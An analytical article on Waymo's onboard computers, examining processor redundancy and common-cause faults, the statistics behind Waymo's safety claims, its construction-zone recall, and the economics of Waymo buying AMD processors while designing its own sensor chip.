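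A second half makes a complete failure of the car's computer much less likely if the two halves fail independently. Suppose each half fails once in 100,000 hours (an invented rate, since Waymo publishes none). A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 16 hours a day runs for about 23.4 million hours a year, so with one half per car it would have about 234 failures a year. With two, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion. The fleet would lose both halves of a computer about once in 430 years.

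Even that is too pessimistic, because the car needs the second half only until it stops, not for an hour. If it can stop safely within a minute, the second half would have to fail in that minute for the car to lose control.

### Faults that affect both halves

Real faults aren't fully independent. Both halves sit in the same boot and may share a coolant pump, a power supply and a batch of faulty parts. If a fraction β of each half's failures affects both at once, and p is the chance that one half fails in an hour, then

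chance of losing both = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p at 1 in 100,000, the results for the fleet are:

| Share of common faults (β) | Chance of losing both halves, per hour | Fleet total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 99 million | 0.24 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 2.3 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 23 |

If just 1% of failures affect both halves at once, a total failure is about 1,000 times as likely as it would be if the halves failed independently. Halving each processor's probability of failure, p, would then only halve the risk. Stopping within a minute doesn't help if both halves fail together.

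A software bug is the most obvious fault that two processors can share. Identical processors that run the same program on the same sensor data will usually make the same mistake at the same moment. For example, a program might count milliseconds in a 32-bit number that overflows after 24.9 days. If both processors started at the same time, they would also fail at the same time. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in much this way in 1996. Its two guidance units ran the same software, and a number too large for its format shut down the backup unit, then the main unit no more than 72 ms later.

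A defect in the processor's design has the same effect. Some of Intel's original Pentium processors gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Two of these processors running side by side would have given the same wrong answer, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error.

Waymo's mix of sensors is a better example of protection against shared faults. Waymo (2026) explains that lidar and radar fill in when a camera's view is limited. A second camera behind the same dirty windscreen would help much less.

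### Whether a second supplier would help

Waymo could apply the same idea to its processors by putting an AMD chip in one half and an Intel or Arm chip in the other. That would protect it from a design defect in one company's chip or a faulty update to the chip's low-level software. There is no sign that Waymo does this, though the companies haven't said that AMD is the only supplier of CPUs.

A second chip supplier wouldn't protect the car from a mistake in Waymo's software, since both chips would run the same program. It wouldn't add a second coolant pump either. If half of the common faults come from software, 30% from shared power and cooling, and 20% from the processor's design, a second supplier would remove at most the last 20%. In the 1% case, total failures would fall from 2.3 a year to 1.9. These shares are guesses, but a second supplier would make a large difference only if processor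 design caused most of the common faults.

Waymo would also have to test everything on two processors. The two chips would finish tasks at different times and might round numbers differently, so the software would have to distinguish harmless differences from faults. An AMD and an Intel chip could run the same compiled program, while adding an Arm chip would bring more variety but also more work.

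The money would probably be better spent on separate pumps and power supplies, or on a simple program for stopping the car. Different engineers would write this program and it would rely on different sensors, so it might still work after a mistake in the main software disabled both halves.

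## What the safety record shows about the hardware

The December announcement of the processor deal also included a safety claim. According to Mitchell, Waymo says its system is "statistically up to 20 times safer than human drivers" for serious-injury crashes in the areas where it operates. That figure is based on about three crashes, and Waymo's cars drove nearly all the miles it covers with older computers, so it doesn't show that better processors will make the cars safer.

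### Where the figure comes from

On 24 September 2026, Waymo wrote that its cars had been in "95% fewer (20x fewer)" crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. The analysis covers driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Waymo served 15 cities by December, so the phrase "the areas where it operates" covers more places than the data.

According to Waymo's safety data page, its cars had 55 fewer crashes over 271.3 million miles than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. These numbers imply about 3 crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. That is 19.3 times fewer, or 20 times fewer if the reduction is rounded to 95%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

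| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.39 | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.21 | 57.9 | 3 |

The figure of 20 combines all five areas, so "up to" may mean that it is the best result among types of crash rather than among areas. Waymo's cars had 5.6 times fewer crashes with any injury, and about 5.5 times fewer in which any vehicle's airbag went off.

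Waymo may have had no serious crashes in a city because it has driven too few miles there to expect many. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes an earlier update in which Waymo estimated that a typical driver would have had 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars drove in Atlanta. An average human driver would still have about a 30% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where 10 were expected, the chance is about 1 in 20,000.

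### How certain it is

Waymo's charts show 95% confidence intervals as error bars but don't give their values. A standard calculation of the interval for 3 crashes against 58 gives a reduction of 85% to 99%, or 7 to 94 times fewer crashes. The data are therefore good evidence of a large reduction but poor evidence that it is 20-fold. One more serious Waymo crash would have lowered the figure to 14.5.

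The number has also risen quickly. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles, which The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) gives as a 13-fold reduction. By March 2026, Waymo's data showed a 94% reduction, with 47 fewer crashes over about 221 million miles. That implies 3 crashes instead of 50, or about 17 times fewer. The later increase came from driving another 51 million miles by June without a serious crash, which kept the total at 3. At Waymo's average so far of one crash per 90 million miles, a run of that length is more likely than not, even if the driving doesn't improve.

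Missing police reports could move the figure the other way. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. With only three confirmed crashes, one more confirmed by a late report would noticeably change the figure.

### What other studies found

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that US law requires of driverless-car operators and sorted crashes into 11 types. They calculated human rates from state crash and mileage records, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's rate was 85% lower than the human rate for serious-injury crashes and 96% lower for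 intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. At today's benchmark rate, an 85% reduction would mean about 2 serious-injury crashes instead of 12.

Driverless-car operators have to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, therefore counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, as judged from the description of each crash. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the 82% that Waymo reports.

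For its study, the IIHS made its own judgements but relied on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage. The study also can't test the 20-times claim, because only two of the 64 crashes caused a serious injury. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) quotes Waymo welcoming the study as confirmation of its own analyses.

### Disputes about the human benchmark

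San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 crashes expected of human drivers, so the claim depends heavily on the benchmark there. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the city is 6.71 crashes with any injury per million miles, while the IIHS estimate, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27.

Part of the gap arises because Waymo raises the human rate by about 47% to account for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS averaged over the whole urban area. This weighting is reasonable for a taxi service that works mainly in busy districts, but it has a large effect on the result. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury benchmark for unreported crashes, which probably favours the human drivers. If the San Francisco benchmark for serious crashes were half as high, the overall factor would fall from 19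 to about 14.

Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from all US operators with crashes that police recorded for human drivers. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human-driven crashes, 28% of all the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes with people aboard. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference between human-driven and driverless crashes.

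Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This answers the objection well for injuries in general but doesn't settle the size of the effect on serious ones. Even if having passengers in every car would have doubled Waymo's serious crashes from three to six, human drivers would still have had nearly ten times as many.

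Streetsblog USA complains that human drivers set too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues also note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo says it compares its cars with all drivers to measure their effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a stricter comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the newness of its cars explains little of its advantage.

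### Whether better processors would make the cars safer

Waymo's cars can't drive without their onboard computers, but that doesn't mean the computers cause the remaining crashes. A faster processor helps if the car detects a danger but brakes too late. It can also leave time for a larger neural network, which might recognise a pedestrian one camera frame earlier. More reliable hardware would reduce how often a car has to fall back on half of its computer.

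AMD's processors probably matter most for delay and reliability, since other chips are better suited to running the large neural networks. CBT News' *Waymo details custom chip built to speed up robotaxi reaction time* reports that Waymo built its own ASIC to make reactions faster, so it would be hard to credit any improvement to AMD alone.

The computer could also have done little to prevent many of the remaining crashes. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was standing still before 28 of the 64 crashes. The researchers judged that the car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10. If a better computer had prevented all 10 and no others, the crash rate would have fallen by 16%.

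A car that reacts faster could also avoid some crashes that other drivers cause. When Waymo simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the system avoided 82% of those in which it had to respond to another road user's mistake. But a car waiting at a red light can rarely avoid being hit from behind. Waymo's rear-end crashes with any injury are only 48% below the human benchmark, compared with 96% for its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

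### Why the record can't isolate the processor

The safety data include only about 20 weeks of driverless service by the sixth-generation system. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 1,000 miles per car each week. Even if all 300 Ojais in service in August had run for all 20 weeks, they would have driven about 6 million miles, or 2% of the total. The 20-times figure therefore comes almost entirely from earlier hardware, which may or may not have included AMD processors.

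Waymo combines the safety data from all its hardware and software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. This problem is severe for serious crashes because they are so rare. At one per 90 million miles, a group of 300 cars would take nearly six years, on average, to have one.

Crashes with any injury are more common, at 0.67 per million miles, but small improvements are still hard to detect. If a new computer reduced these crashes by 20%, Waymo would need about 270 million miles of driving, as much as its whole record contains, to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement with a standard statistical test, even if it knew the old rate exactly.

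Waymo also rarely changes the processor without changing other parts of the system. CBT News reports that Waymo's computing power has increased 20-fold in eight years, but its sensors, software and training data changed over the same period. No published study separates the processor's effect from the effects of those other changes. Waymo could estimate the processor's effect in simulation by replaying the same near-misses with the same software and changing only the processing delay.

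### The construction-zone recall

Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. It therefore doesn't cover the setting of the company's June 2026 recall, which followed cars driving into closed freeway construction zones. That recall was Waymo's second in just over a month (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026) and its sixth overall (The Next Web, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*).

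Waymo wrote *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which is published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report covers 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report also refers to unspecified "other events", so there may have been more than these 13. It mentions no collisions, and a crash count wouldn't include drives like these even if it covered freeways.

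After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations, then imposed new restrictions on 19 May. When it first filed the recall on 17 June, it had not yet described a finished remedy. In the 2 July version, Waymo says that it began updating the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, about five weeks after the second restrictions began, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. By August it was preparing driverless tests on Dallas freeways.

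The report gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It doesn't mention late results, overheating or a failed chip.

Wrong priorities are a decision error. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 50 to staying near a stopped lorry and 10 to driving between cones. It will drive between the cones. A processor twice as fast will only make that choice sooner, and a backup computer running the same software would make the same choice. To correct the error, Waymo has to change the penalties or add a rule that keeps the car out of closed lanes.

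The failure to recognise a construction zone is harder to classify. The network may have been trained on too few examples of closed ramps, which more computing power in the car wouldn't fix. Or it may have been too small to pick out cones and signs reliably at freeway speed, in which case a more powerful computer could help by running a larger network. The report doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

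The computers don't seem to have been the main obstacle, because Waymo's recall remedy improved the recognition of construction zones and changed the priorities through software, on the hardware already in the cars. But the update also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to help. Both measures could partly compensate for recognition that the older computers can't do well enough, so better hardware might still help.

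## Why Waymo buys processors and what AMD gains

Waymo designs its own sensor chip but buys merchant processors, which a supplier sells to many customers. The usual argument for this mix is that a custom chip is worth the money for a task that is unusual and changes little, provided the company can spread the design cost over enough machines. General-purpose CPUs are already good and improve every year, with other customers paying for most of the improvement. This argument explains most of what Waymo has done, although Waymo's neural networks change more than a task suited to a custom chip would.

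### Which tasks deserve a custom chip

Chipmakers design for large groups of buyers, so a company with a rare task has to buy a chip that suits the task poorly or pay to develop its own. Waymo's driving system is one of the few products that must combine data from 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars within milliseconds. As TechRepublic points out, Waymo can design its own chips for the latency, power and backup requirements of driving, though custom chips won't make sense for every company.

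Waymo had already chosen to design its own lidar instead of buying it. A top-of-the-range unit cost about $75,000 in 2009, when there was very little demand. In 2017 Waymo said its own design had cut the cost by more than 90%. It can't expect a similar saving from designing its own CPUs, because chipmakers already sell them by the million in a competitive market.

Stability matters because a chip takes years to design and the car then runs for several more. If design takes three years and the car lasts five, engineers have to guess what the software will need eight years ahead. Some guesses are safe, such as that cameras with colour filters will still need demosaicing.

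Neural networks are harder to predict. Eight years ago, most image networks were convolutional, meaning that they mainly compared neighbouring pixels. Transformers, which can compare every part of an input with every other part, were used mostly for text. A chip that could run only convolutions would be a poor purchase now. Waymo says its chip handles both kinds, which makes it somewhat less efficient but more likely to stay useful if network designs change again.

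The ordinary code around the networks can change within weeks, as it did after the construction-zone recall. That code belongs on a CPU.

### The design cost per car

Waymo hasn't published what its chip cost. We can assume a total of $200 million for engineers, design software, purchased circuit blocks and factory set-up. This is lower than industry estimates of about $500 million for a large 5-nanometre chip because those estimates include a lot of software, and Waymo bought several of the blocks ready-made.

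| Assumed design cost | Per car, 4,000 cars | Per car, 20,000 cars | Per car, 100,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $25,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| $200 million | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| $500 million | $125,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |

Manufacturing adds much less. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 290 chips of 208 square millimetres. If 250 of them work and the wafer costs $17,000, the silicon costs $68 per chip. Packaging and testing might double that, so even seven chips would cost under $1,000 per car.

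The column for 4,000 cars understates the chip's cost per car, because most of Waymo's current cars are Jaguars with older computers. The $200 million comes to about $670,000 for each of the roughly 300 Ojais in service in August. Waymo evidently designed the chip for a fleet it didn't have yet. Adding 16,000 cars to reach 20,000 would bring the cost down to $12,500 for each new car.

Whether buying would have been cheaper depends on how many cars Waymo equips. Nvidia's Jetson T5000, a computer module for robots, launched in 2025 at $2,999 in orders of at least 1,000. It isn't a substitute for Waymo's chip, but its price is a rough guide to what neural-network hardware costs on the open market. If Waymo had needed two of these for each car, and its own chips cost $1,000 per car to make, the custom design would save about $5,000 a car, and it would take 40,000 cars to recover $200 million.

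The chip probably doesn't pay for itself at 20,000 cars on hardware prices alone. But a taxi company can afford to spend more on each car's computer than a company selling private cars. At 125 rides a week, a Waymo car gives 32,500 rides in five years, so a design cost of $10,000 per car adds 31 cents to each ride, and $50,000 adds $1.54. Waymo might accept that cost for a faster response, or for a computer that leaves more room in the boot.

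### Why a CPU is different

Designing its own CPU would save Waymo only the difference between AMD's price and its own manufacturing cost. Suppose AMD's processors cost $2,000 per car, and Waymo could make an equivalent with licensed Arm cores for $300 after spending $200 million on the design. Waymo would save $1,700 per car and need about 118,000 cars to recover the design cost.

If AMD's processors cost $8,000 per car, though, the break-even point would fall to 26,000 cars, not far above Waymo's reported target for the end of 2027. Buying therefore makes much more financial sense if the car needs two small processors rather than two large ones.

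Both calculations assume that Waymo's CPU would match AMD's and keep up as AMD's improves. AMD spent about $6.5 billion on research and development in 2024, and its data-centre customers fund far more of that than Waymo could. Cloud providers offer more than 540 types of rentable machine with AMD's "Turin" server processors (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD began selling the next generation, "Venice", in the third quarter of 2026. Embedded versions may arrive later, but a customer like Waymo gets the better cores without paying for a new design each time.

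AMD similarly argues that commercially available processors let Kodiak concentrate on building the truck platform. As a supplier, AMD has an interest in making this argument, but it is hard to see how a company of Kodiak's size could justify designing a server-class CPU.

OpenAI is a more telling example because it could afford to design its own CPU. According to Kovar, it chose AMD's Turin processors as the hosts for its first custom AI accelerators. Like Waymo, it put its design effort into neural-network hardware and bought the CPU that directs it.

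Google uses its own Axion CPU to host some of its AI chips. It can spread the cost of designing it over a very large number of servers, and it licenses the core design from Arm. This suggests that AMD's place in Waymo's cars is fairly secure at 20,000 cars and less secure at several hundred thousand.

### Tesla's chip

Tesla designs its own driving chip mostly because it sells enough cars to spread out the design cost. It used hardware from Mobileye and then Nvidia before introducing its own computer in 2019. Tesla delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, so a $200 million design cost would come to roughly $125 per car if spread over that year's deliveries.

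Tesla also buys parts that others already make well. Its driving chip has CPU cores licensed from Arm, and since 2021 many of its cars have used AMD Ryzen processors to run the touchscreen. Tesla's example therefore supports mixing custom and bought parts, though it divides them differently from Waymo.

But it also shows a weakness in the $200 million calculation for a Waymo CPU. Waymo is already designing chips, so it could add licensed Arm cores to one of them instead of starting a separate project. If that cost $20 million and saved the same $1,700 per car, Waymo would recover the money after about 12,000 cars.

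Waymo's existing x86 software and the extra silicon and heat that come with fast cores probably explain why it hasn't built processor cores into its own chip. Design cost alone can't explain it. Waymo would also have to fix the number and speed of the cores years before knowing how much ordinary code the cars would run. With a separate processor, it can put a faster AMD chip on the next circuit board and leave its own chip unchanged.

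### Nvidia's complete computers

Companies can also buy a computer from Nvidia instead of designing their own. Nvidia's Drive computers come with an operating system and development tools, and Nvidia also supplies driving software. It can spread the design cost over several carmakers, so none of them has to sell enough cars to justify its own chip.

This suits companies that want to enter the business quickly. Uber, for instance, said in October 2025 that it aimed to build a fleet of 100,000 driverless vehicles on Nvidia's platform, starting the expansion in 2027. Uber coordinates rides and works with other companies' driving systems, so it has little reason to start by designing a sensor chip.

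Waymo already has the software, the sensors and the sensor chip. If it bought a complete Nvidia computer, it would pay for some functions it already has and have to adapt its software to the new hardware. It would also rely more on a company that supplies its competitors.

Buying would have been a better choice if Waymo's chip had turned out late or slow. A company can usually test a working sample of a computer before buying it, but a company that designs its own chip finds out whether it will be late or slow only after spending most of the money.

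### The work of combining suppliers

A mixed computer takes more work to put together. Each processor has its own drivers, firmware (low-level software stored in the hardware) and bugs. If Waymo's chip, an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU each have three firmware versions in use, there are 27 possible combinations, and a fault might appear in only one. If a result arrives late, engineers have to work out whether the cause is a chip, the connection between two chips or Waymo's scheduling code.

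Waymo says that moving from off-the-shelf components to custom systems meant rethinking the computer's physical design and architecture. If 50 engineers worked on integration at $400,000 a year each, they would cost $20 million a year, or about $1,400 per car at 14,000 new cars a year. That could rival the price of the AMD processors.

This is a lot of work. A complete computer from one supplier would reduce it, but Waymo would still have to connect its sensors and test its software. Waymo's seven named partners also don't all add equally to the work. Memory and flash storage mostly follow industry standards, so switching suppliers is easier for them than for a GPU.

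Having several suppliers doesn't protect Waymo from shortages either if each makes a different essential part. With seven suppliers, each with a 2% chance of a serious delay in a given year, the chance of at least one delay that year is about 13%. To protect itself, Waymo would need two suppliers for the same part.

TSMC makes Waymo's chip and most of AMD's and Nvidia's advanced processors, so a long stoppage at its factories in Taiwan could interrupt the supply of all three.

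### From Intel to AMD

Waymo's relationship with Intel was much like its current one with AMD. In September 2017, Intel announced a collaboration with Waymo and said the two had worked together since 2009. Intel technology, including Xeon server processors and Arria FPGAs, handled sensor processing, general computing and connectivity in Waymo's Chrysler Pacifica minivans.

By August 2026, Waymo's own chip was doing much of the sensor processing, and the company's list of partners, which may be incomplete, didn't include Intel. Waymo hasn't said when or why Intel's role changed, but the change closely fits the economic argument, since Waymo took over the unusual task of sensor processing and kept buying general-purpose processors.

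Nvidia's role today is less clear. It probably supplies GPUs, perhaps for the networks that choose the car's actions, but Waymo hasn't confirmed this.

In August, Bloomberg presented Waymo's chip as a way to diversify away from outside suppliers. That fairly describes what happened to sensor processing. But the AMD agreement ties part of Waymo's computer to an outside supplier for several years, so the description doesn't fit the agreement if "diversify away" means becoming independent.

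Buying from AMD makes more sense if Waymo's aim is to avoid depending on any one company. Waymo's own sensor chip reduces the neural-network hardware it needs from outside suppliers, and a separate AMD processor lets it buy its CPU and GPU from different companies. Its chip team also gives it some bargaining power, since AMD has to consider that Waymo could eventually design a replacement.

The custom chip may not have made Waymo much less dependent on suppliers overall, because it brought new ones. Waymo can often replace a standard part with a competitor's, but it can't move the finished chip design to another factory without substantial rework.

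### What a design win brings AMD

The agreement gives AMD a design win, meaning a customer has chosen its chip for a product. A design win brings in little money at first. AMD earns most of the revenue as it ships processors for the finished machines, after the customer has tested the chip, built it into a circuit board and started production. If the customer delays the product or sells fewer than planned, AMD earns less.

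AMD expects more than $18 billion of embedded design wins in 2026, according to 中财网's *Waymo牵手AMD加速Robotaxi落地 物理AI成新增长引擎* (2026). Such totals usually estimate sales over the life of customers' products, so they aren't comparable with one year's revenue. If Waymo bought $2,000 of processors for each of 14,000 cars a year over five years, it would spend $140 million, less than 1% of the $18 billion.

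AMD's embedded revenue was $1.109 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 29% on a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). That was about 8% of the company's revenue. The embedded business made an operating profit of $453 million, or 41% of its sales. Blackwood (2026) calculates in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* that the data-centre business made about 34%. Embedded sales are therefore unusually profitable for AMD, though a large buyer may negotiate some of that profit away.

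Part of the 29% growth was a recovery. AMD's embedded revenue fell 3% to $3.5 billion in 2025 because customers were using up chips they already held. The growth also came before the December announcement. Even if Waymo was already buying processors, its fleet was too small to explain much of the increase of about $250 million between the two third quarters.

### How much Waymo could buy

AMD's sales to Waymo depend on how many cars Waymo equips each year, not on the size of its fleet. If Waymo kept its fleet at 20,000 cars and replaced each one after five years, it would need 4,000 new computers a year. While it is still expanding, it needs more. Growing from 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 20,000 by the end of 2027 would take about 14,000 computers a year.

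The price has not been disclosed, so any value per car is an assumption. AMD's list prices run from a few hundred dollars for a small server processor to around $5,000 for one with 48 cores, and large customers generally pay less. Two processors per car might therefore cost between $500 and $8,000.

| Cars equipped in a year | Sales at $500 a car | Sales at $2,000 a car | Sales at $8,000 a car |
|---|---|---|---|
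| 4,000 (steady fleet of 20,000) | $2 million | $8 million | $32 million |
| 14,000 (growth to 20,000 by end of 2027) | $7 million | $28 million | $112 million |
| 20,000 (steady fleet of 100,000) | $10 million | $40 million | $160 million |
| 50,000 (much faster growth) | $25 million | $100 million | $400 million |

At the third-quarter rate, the embedded business brings in about $4.4 billion a year, so 1% of it is $44 million. Waymo would have to equip this many cars a year to reach that:

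| Value per car | Cars a year for 1% of embedded revenue |
|---|---|
| $500 | 89,000 |
| $2,000 | 22,000 |
| $8,000 | 5,500 |

Waymo could pass 1% during its planned expansion if the processors are expensive, but if they are cheap, it would need to equip more cars in a year than it has ever had on the road to reach that level.

The table's figure of 50,000 cars is possible. An article carried by the share-trading platform Webull describes Waymo's factory in Mesa, Arizona, as scaling towards tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Waymo may also expand abroad. It set up a German company in June, which Just Auto takes as preparation for a possible European launch. But Waymo would need permits, depots and passengers for all those cars, and the factory may build fewer than it has capacity for.

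Even the optimistic cases are small beside AMD's other businesses. Kovar reports that the company is planning for a double-digit fall in the number of PCs sold in 2027. A 10% fall in AMD's revenue from PC processors would cost it about $1.2 billion a year, which is 42 times what Waymo would spend at $2,000 a car during its planned expansion.

### The rise in AMD's shares

AMD's shares rose 8.4% on 1 December, which Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) connects with Waymo's choice of AMD processors. 中财网 had reported a rise of more than 7% earlier that day. The agreement's value has not been disclosed.

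The market was already rising that morning, with technology and AI shares regaining part of what they had lost in a "brutal" sell-off (Choe, 2026, *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*). By the close, the Nasdaq Composite index was up 1.31% and Nvidia was up 2.7%. Chipmakers did particularly well, with Intel and Broadcom rising more than 5%, Arm more than 4% and TSMC more than 3% (卢, 2026, *美股半导体、存储、光通信全线上涨*).

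Those five companies' shares rose by roughly 4% on average, which leaves about half of AMD's rise to be explained by news specific to AMD. Even that half probably overstates the Waymo effect, because AMD's shares often move more than those of other chipmakers. Intel's shares also rose that day, which would have been unlikely if investors had thought AMD was taking important business from Intel, its main x86 competitor.

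Even the remaining 4% is hard to justify from the sales estimates. AMD's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $53.5 billion a year, and 4% of that is $2.1 billion. The largest figure in the sales table is $400 million, which would require both very fast growth and very expensive processors. The comparison is crude because share prices reflect expected profits over many years, but the gap is more than fivefold.

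Investors may have expected the agreement to lead to business with other customers, or they may have been eager to buy any AI shares. Another chipmaker, Cerebras, rose 17% the same day after announcing a partnership with Nvidia. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that chipmakers fell back soon afterwards, on 2 December, when Nvidia lost more than 3%.

### Whether other customers will follow

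AMD may gain more from naming Waymo as a customer than from selling it processors. A company that builds delivery robots or driverless trucks takes a risk by choosing a processor nobody has used for that purpose. The chip may overheat, or a device driver bug may appear only after months of use. If AMD has already fixed such problems for Waymo, the next customer can expect fewer of them. Waymo is also about as demanding a customer as AMD could find, since its cars carry passengers without a driver.

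Mitchell describes the agreement as another industrial use for AMD's embedded chips, beyond data centres and personal computers. With Waymo and Kodiak, AMD has a driverless taxi company and a driverless truck company as customers. Its salespeople can cite both, which is especially useful because Nvidia dominates the discussion of AI in cars.

Other companies can't easily copy Waymo's purchase. They don't know which AMD processor it uses, and most of them don't have a custom chip to run the perception networks, so they may still prefer a complete Nvidia computer. AMD is trying to supply more of the computer. It has agreed to buy Taalas, which designs specialised chips that run neural networks with little delay, although Blackwood doesn't link the purchase to cars.

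AMD also has few similar customers to sell to, because Tesla has its own driving chip and not many other companies run large driverless fleets. At $2,000 a machine, new customers would have to buy processors for about 220,000 machines a year to add even 10% to AMD's embedded revenue. Industrial and warehouse robots could reach such numbers more easily than taxis, but many of them would use much cheaper chips.

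Intel's experience suggests that having Waymo as a customer may not win AMD many others. Intel could publicly name Waymo as a customer in 2017, the year it also bought Mobileye, a leading supplier of driver-assistance technology, for about $15 billion. Mobileye sold large numbers of its own chips to carmakers, but Intel's processors didn't become the standard choice for driverless cars, and in 2025 Intel decided to wind down its separate automotive chip business. Waymo's name may help AMD get a meeting with the next customer, but that customer will still compare AMD's processors with Nvidia's.
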